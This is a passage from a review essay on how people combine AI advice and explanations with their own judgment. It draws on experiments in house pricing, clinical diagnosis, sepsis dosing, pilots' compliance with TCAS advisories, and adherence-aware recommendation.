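| Prompts | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did |
|---|---|
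| None | $17,466 |
| At the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

People in every group beat the model, but neither kind of prompt significantly changed their accuracy. The single prompt appeared to increase errors among the 492 people with less experience of browsing homes for sale. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made them distrust the model without helping them to correct it. The increase was barely significant, and the analysis probably overstates its precision because each person priced 12 houses and the analysis didn't allow for differences between people.

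The constant reminders brought experienced people's estimates closer to a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing facts. Without reminders, experienced people were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. One who had seen only the first prompt wrote, "The model predictions did not help my own predictions at all", and gave the missing information as a reason.

People may have had little left to learn, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. They had only eight facts to consider, and the feedback had already shown them when the model was wrong. Across all groups, 80% of people mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Reminders might help more in a job with hundreds of facts and no feedback. The reminders also named the missing facts without indicating how much each should change the estimate.

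That omission can lead to double-counting. Heating type predicted prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other facts already contained most of the same information. Someone told that the model does not use heating type might therefore adjust the price for something the model had already captured indirectly. Holstein and colleagues found no sign of this, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so people could easily have learned to ignore it.

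### One weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found a different mistake. People tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give each the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

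In an invented example, a shop manager predicts sales of two products, always giving equal weight to her own prediction and the algorithm's. She knows about a promotion that will add 40 sales of one product. She has no special knowledge about the other, so her prediction for it is only a guess.

| | Algorithm | Manager | Average | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with a promotion | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
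| Product without one | 100 | 130 | 115 | 100 |

She moves too little from the algorithm's prediction when she knows something useful and too much when she doesn't. Changing w would reduce one error and increase the other. She would do better to add 40 to the algorithm's prediction when there is a promotion and leave it unchanged otherwise.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the otherwise black-box algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only to account for their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

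The house-price experiment showed no such gains. A likely reason is that people there had already worked out from feedback what the model was missing. The third experiment also went beyond a reminder by changing what people did with their private information.

A system can apply the same idea in the questions it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast. In its models, this gives more accurate predictions because people's forecasts contain random error. The scout robot could ask, "Have you seen anything that I haven't?" It could then combine the answer with its own readings, keeping track of which readings it had already counted.

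### When advice stops people looking

Advice can worsen decisions even if people combine evidence perfectly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. She stops gathering when more information is no longer worth the effort to her. They judge her decision by its result alone and leave out her effort, which other people seldom see.

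In their main example, a patient has one of three conditions. Not treating is worth 0 in every case.

| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

A doctor who knew every patient's condition would treat the low-risk and severe cases, for an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Without AI, the doctor orders some tests and achieves an average value of 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting the tests' cost of 0.244.

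Suppose an AI now identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients immediately. Among the rest, one in three would benefit slightly from treatment and two in three would be harmed, so further tests are no longer worth their cost and the doctor treats none of them. The average value is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is 17.6% lower than without the AI. The doctor is better off overall because they spend nothing on tests, but low-risk patients whom the tests would have identified now go untreated.

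To find out when this can happen, let G(b) be the quality of the decision that someone reaches from a starting belief b, after gathering as much information as she finds worthwhile. Advice replaces her starting belief with one of several new beliefs, which average out to the original. It does harm if

average of G over the new beliefs < G(original belief)

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.364. No advice can do this kind of harm if G is convex. This means that a straight line between any two points on G's graph never passes below the graph. Otherwise, some advice will do harm from some starting belief.

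Chen and colleagues prove that G is always convex when there are only two states. If the scout robot's partner needs to know only whether a building is safe or dangerous, and she interprets the advice correctly, the advice cannot make her decisions worse on average by discouraging her from looking further. If chemicals and gunmen call for different equipment, there are at least three states and the guarantee no longer applies, though the advice won't always make her decisions worse.

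Advice can also draw attention to the wrong question. In another example, someone sorts cases into three important categories and a routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine leads her to spend less effort telling the important categories apart. The loss is only about 0.6%, but it again occurs even though she uses every piece of information correctly.

Making advice more informative can worsen decisions before it improves them. Whenever some advice does harm, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative advice with this pattern. Advice can become good enough to discourage people from checking before it is good enough to replace the checks. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions.

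This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where an easy-to-follow explanation reduced over-reliance, but the highlighted path in those experiments made the advice easier to check. In the model, easier interpretation instead makes it easier to act on the advice without checking anything else. A counterfactual that lists further checks gives the person something to look for, while a comparison of expected outcomes may only reassure her that she can stop checking.

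The model is theoretical, and real people may not weigh whether more information is worth gathering as carefully as it assumes. In related evidence, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluators record follow-up tests, searches and checks as well as final decisions. The scout robot experiments could not have detected this kind of harm, because they measured whether people wore the gear and gave them no way to investigate a building further before choosing.

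## What does this mean for aviation, medicine and other safety-critical work?

Doctors and pilots have training that the treasure hunters lacked, and they answer for the results when they follow bad advice, so they might be harder to mislead. But few experiments have tested explanations on such people, and Lee and Chew's experiment with counterfactuals included only seven therapists. Most of the evidence from realistic work concerns other kinds of explanation, or advice with no explanation.

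### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with an ordinary AI model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

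Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that figure.

| | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that heat maps protect clinicians, though it can't rule out a useful benefit.

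A biased model does much more harm than an ordinary one does good. If the estimates are right, a hospital that used the AI without explanations would benefit overall only when the model was biased in fewer than about one in five cases. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not the rule the model applied. The University of Michigan article gives the example of a model that learns from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model might treat being female as a sign of lower risk. A counterfactual such as "Had this patient been a man, I would have rated heart failure as likely" could reveal this. The doctor can see that the patient is a woman and may know that the rule is wrong, just as someone who knows the town can correct the scout robot's assumption about how common danger is.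 But the system would have to pick that counterfactual out of many true ones, and the experiment did not test whether doctors would notice it.

A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people found counterfactual explanations easier to understand and more trustworthy than two other kinds, but the participants were not medical experts.

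### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for sepsis, saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, and could then change their doses. The screen showed four explanations at once. One of them, the difference in expected value between treatments, resembles a policy-based justification.

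Eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation got 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The doctors seem to have noticed the problem from the recommended dose, without needing the explanations.

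The doctors' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. That suggests they mostly resisted the unsafe doses, although those doses may also have been further from what they had first prescribed. Fluid doses did not follow this pattern, and were on average 155 millilitres an hour away from the unsafe recommendations and 171 away from the safe ones. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the study can't show whether any of them helped.

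The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that chose explanations by asking doctors which type they liked could easily choose one they ignore.

Doctors use such systems selectively. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that most of the 24 intensive-care doctors who tried another sepsis tool used its advice for some of their decisions.

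### When the pilot supplies the counterfactual

In the closest thing to a test of counterfactuals in aviation, *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) asked users to give counterfactuals to the system instead of receiving them. The system, Cognitive Shadow, learns how one person makes decisions and alerts her when a choice departs from her usual pattern, which might mean that she is tired or distracted.

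The 44 participants were students and employees at a Canadian university, not pilots. They had to decide whether to fly on towards a storm, go round it by one of two routes, or fly over it. They could weigh fuel against distance from the storm however they chose, as long as they had enough fuel and avoided the most intense area.

After 130 such choices, everyone worked through 20 more cases in which they also named their second-best option and changed one fact to make it the best. Someone who had gone round a storm might say she would have flown over it if the top had been 3,000 feet lower. An altered case can show roughly where a person's decision threshold is, whereas an ordinary choice shows only which side of it a case falls on.

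For half the participants, the system learned from the altered cases as well as the ordinary ones. It predicted 59% of their first choices in new cases, compared with 72% for the other half. When Ramon Alaman and colleagues trained both versions of the system for every participant, accuracy was 63.6% with the altered cases and 67.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap came from differences between the people, since the figures imply that the first half would have been about 9 points harder to predict even without the altered cases.

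The altered cases were more useful when people had made only small changes, which makes sense because an example far beyond the threshold gives little information about where the threshold lies. Ramon Alaman and colleagues cite an earlier study of sonar analysts in which people who could change many facts at once struggled to produce any counterfactuals.

When the system predicted a different option from the one a person chose, it recommended its prediction. People accepted about half of these recommendations when the system had learned only from ordinary choices, and about a third when it had also learned from altered cases. Because each person set their own priorities, there was no correct answer to judge these decisions against. The study measured compliance with a model of the person's own habits, and does not show whether a pilot would make better decisions after receiving a counterfactual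 explanation from the system.

### Showing the conditions or explaining the advice

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared explanations with information about the surroundings. 180 online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to execute or abort a probe's landing. They saw six charts of the planned descent, made a first decision, received an AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right only 60% of the time and made its mistakes in particular weather conditions.

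One group had only the charts and the AI's advice. A second group first saw the context, which included the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry. A third got a one-sentence explanation with the advice, such as a warning that the heating looked risky, and a fourth got both the context and the explanation. The explanation always supported the recommendation. When the AI was wrong, it cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its advice, so an attentive person could catch the error.

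People made about 70% of decisions correctly without context or explanations, and about 80% with either or both. They also agreed with wrong advice less often, with the rate falling towards 40%. If the rate was exactly 40%, they must have followed about 93% of the right advice to be correct 80% of the time.

Srivastava and Feigh found that people who saw only explanations changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often, and they conclude that context led to less over-reliance than explanations did. But that measure counts changes towards right advice as well as wrong advice. The evidence for a difference between the groups is also weaker than they suggest, because they report a p-value below 0.0001 but their F statistic implies about 0.02.

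Before they saw the charts, the context groups also had the advantage of an AI assessment of whether the conditions were risky, which was always correct. The groups without explanations came from earlier experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. The result still fits the finding from the scout robot's microphone that people can recognise a system's mistakes when they have information that distinguishes the situations in which it fails.

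### Why don't pilots follow collision warnings?

Aviation has much better data on compliance than on explanations. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off if one comes too close. According to OPSGROUP, international rules require pilots to follow this instruction, called a resolution advisory, unless doing so would create a greater danger, such as hitting high ground or stalling.

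Pilots often don't follow advisories from TCAS, the collision avoidance system. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a study of nine million flight hours, Drozdowski and Michalski classified 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34%.

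The figures vary with the type of advisory and how long it lasts. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), uses radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and scores responses at several times, including 8 and 12 seconds. More pilots had responded correctly by 12 seconds than by 8, but nearly a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%. About half of pilots failed to reach the required rate, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

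A pilot who climbs too slowly may have accepted the advice and carried it out badly. In that case, a more persuasive justification would not help her. Measured compliance also depends heavily on how it is scored. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* that pilots complied, on average, for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but complied throughout in only 68% of runs.

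Pritchett and Fleming also tried several remedies. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, while a training programme was effective. When advisories were carried out automatically, full compliance increased overall but fell greatly for "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft has to pass through the other aircraft's altitude.

Pilots could receive more TCAS training. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots practise rarer manoeuvres such as crossing climbs only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots in cases where nobody followed the advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Airbus also offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps the crew fly them.

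None of this tests justifications, but it shows where they would be hard to use. The longest sentence in the treasure hunt takes over five seconds to read, and the European study was already scoring pilots at eight seconds. Counterfactuals probably belong in the classroom, where an instructor can show a pilot what would have made the system tell her to descend instead, so that she understands the advice before she needs it.

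### Deadlines, rare emergencies and blame

Other work allows more time. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, which examines power grids, railways and air traffic, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. If an overloaded power line will disconnect in 12 minutes and a remedy takes 8 minutes to take effect, the operator has 4 minutes to decide. That is long enough to read an explanation and check one or two facts. A designer could use this calculation to choose how much to show, since an explanation that takes the operator past the last time to decide is worse than none.

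Emergencies are also much rarer than danger in the scout robot's town. Suppose one comes up in every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of emergencies and goes off falsely in 1% of the other checks. The probability that an alarm is real is

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%

About ten alarms in eleven are false, so each alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If ignoring a real emergency is 1,000 times as harmful as responding to an alarm, the operator should respond whenever that chance is above 0.1%, which here means every time. But if over-reliance is measured as the share of false alarms the operator responds to, their rate would be 100%. An explanation that made them more sceptical would improve that rate, but it could also lead them to ignore a real emergency and get someone killed.

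Because emergencies are rare, it is also hard to learn when to doubt the system. The West Point cadets got feedback at every building, but a controller might wait years for similar feedback, so testing has to make up for the lack of experience. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, which reports on a study of 462 participants, recommends measuring how people and AI perform together across a range of challenging cases. Testers who only average results over ordinary cases could miss the few in which the explanation does harm.

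The treasure hunters faced no blame for digging in the wrong place. In air traffic management, as Mussi and colleagues point out, a single supervisor or controller usually makes the final decision. She may follow advice she doubts if her employer punishes people for overriding the system, or reject advice she believes if it punishes them for following bad advice. Either policy could matter more than the wording of an explanation, but none of the experiments here varied these policies. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends deciding before a tool is in use whether the vendor, the hospital or the clinician is accountable when it fails. It also covers the question of who is harmed by each kind of error, since a mistake may harm the patient without the doctor or the vendor noticing.

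### Systems that have not met their users

Two recent proposals would bring explanations of this kind to building sites and roads. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that carries steel beams and can answer "Why?", "Why not?" and "What if?" In one example, a forklift blocks the robot's view, and the robot slows down because its confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required 0.6.

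To answer "What if I step back?", the robot recalculates which safety rules would apply if the worker moved. The limits stay the same, so a worker cannot persuade it to do something unsafe. In another exchange, the worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift by hand, and the robot replies that this would be safe if she stayed within a metre of its right side. She can see round the forklift and the robot can't, so the answer helps her use what she knows. This is much closer to a true counterfactual than anything in the treasure hunt. However, Xu and colleagues have demonstrated it only in a scripted scenario, with no users.

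Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes a way for self-driving cars to explain their actions. If a car braked when another vehicle cut in, its explanation would be that it had meant to change lanes and stay safe, and had put safety first once it detected the other vehicle. Montese and colleagues have applied an earlier version of the method to recordings of real driving, but the paper reports no test of whether passengers understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. Because the explanation describes the car's goals, it would sound just as sensible if the car had braked for a vehicle that wasn't there.

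### Should the system's confidence choose the explanation?

Luebbers and colleagues drew a design rule from their treasure hunt results. The robot should give a policy-based justification if it is highly competent or the person is not, and an environment-based one if it is less competent or the person is an expert. They also sketched an augmented-reality display that switches between the two, showing the user a comparison of results when the drone's confidence in its advice is high and a map of the odds when it is low.

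The case for the rule is that persuasion is useful when the advice is good. Players who got policy-based justifications complied more and found more treasure. They also moved faster, which would matter in an emergency. Medical evidence supports letting confidence decide who leads. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that an AI reading chest X-rays was often more accurate than doctors when the doctors were unsure, while doctors were more accurate when the AI was unsure. A system in which the AI read each X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to a doctor did better than either alone.

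As Luebbers and colleagues word it, though, the rule points to both types of justification when the person and the AI are both competent. An experienced doctor working with an accurate AI meets one condition for a policy-based justification and one for an environment-based one. Luebbers and colleagues partly resolve this by comparing the robot with a person working alone, but that comparison can change from case to case, and a good doctor's advantage often lies in the few cases where she knows something the AI doesn't.

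The main objection to this rule is that a system can be confident and wrong, and it would then give its most persuasive explanation when the person most needs to object. Choosing explanations by the system's confidence protects people only from mistakes it makes with low confidence.

The scout robot would do this in the safer town if it still assumed that 30% of buildings were dangerous. After an alarm, it would confidently report that wearing gear saves 103 seconds on average, when it actually adds about 12 seconds.

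Whether the rule is still worth using depends on how often confident advice is wrong and how serious the consequences are. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations. It is confident in 80, of which 76 are right, and unsure about 20, of which 10 are right. With a policy-based justification, people follow 95% of the advice, right or wrong. With an environment-based justification, they follow 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

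| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch by confidence | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Always show the evidence | 8.6 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Switch, with 14 confident mistakes instead of 4 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 21.6 |
| Always show the evidence, with 14 confident mistakes | 7.6 | 9.6 | 17.2 |

Switching produces fewer errors at first. Even then, always showing the evidence is better if following wrong advice is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. After a fault raises the number of confident mistakes to 14, always showing the evidence is better if that ratio is above about 0.4. If both errors are equally harmful, switching is better only while fewer than about 8% of confident recommendations are wrong.

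These results assume that people can use the evidence, but in the treasure hunt they had little to compare it with. Designers therefore have to measure how people respond to both kinds of justification when the advice is wrong. They also need to check the confidence level against real outcomes where the system will be used, and again after conditions change.

As a side effect, switching formats could help users judge roughly how confident the system is. After a while, they might notice that they get a sentence when the system's confidence is high and a map when it isn't. That could be useful, because stated confidence helped the West Point cadets reject bad advice. But a designer who wants users to know the system's confidence can simply display it alongside the evidence.

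### Advice for people who may ignore it

Instead of trying to raise compliance, a system can choose its advice on the assumption that people will ignore some of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, work out how to do this for decisions made in several steps. Their model mixes the recommended policy with what the person would normally do:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

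Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's usual policy, and θ is the probability that she follows a recommendation. Together they determine π_eff, the policy she actually carries out. Adherence-aware recommendation means choosing the π_alg that makes π_eff perform best, even if another policy would be better for someone who always complied.

In an invented example, a doctor normally gives a drug that cures 80 patients in 100. A new drug cures 84, provided that she lowers the dose the next day. If she forgets, it cures only 60. She is used to the standard drug and would not normally lower the dose. If she follows each recommendation with probability θ, recommending the new drug and then the lower dose cures

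80(1 − θ) + θ[84θ + 60(1 − θ)]

patients in 100.

| Probability of following each recommendation | Cured if the system recommends the new drug | Cured if it recommends the standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0 | 80 |
| 70% | 77.8 | 80 |
| 90% | 81.4 | 80 |
| 100% | 84.0 | 80 |

The new drug is the best treatment, but recommending it does harm unless the doctor follows more than about 83% of the advice, because the plan only works if it is completed. Below that level, a system that accounts for adherence recommends the standard drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large, even when people follow nearly all the advice.

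A justification could change which advice is best. All the harm in this example comes from the doctor not following the second step, lowering the dose, so the system should explain why that step is necessary. If the explanation raised compliance with it to 95%, recommending the new drug would cure about 82 patients in 100, even if the doctor still accepted the drug only 70% of the time. Persuading her to accept the new drug more often without persuading her to lower the dose would make things worse.

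Adapting the advice has worked in practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes to workers. Changing the recommendation for orders where workers were likely to overrule it reduced refusals by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

The model treats refusals as random or worst-case, so it leaves out what a person might know. In another cited study, merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8% overall but increased it for products whose sales were growing. A system that learned only the overall refusal rate would miss that difference. Another problem in medicine is that a doctor who would have followed the whole plan never hears about the better drug. The system could avoid this by naming both treatments and stating the condition: "I would recommend the new drug if you can lower the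 dose tomorrow."
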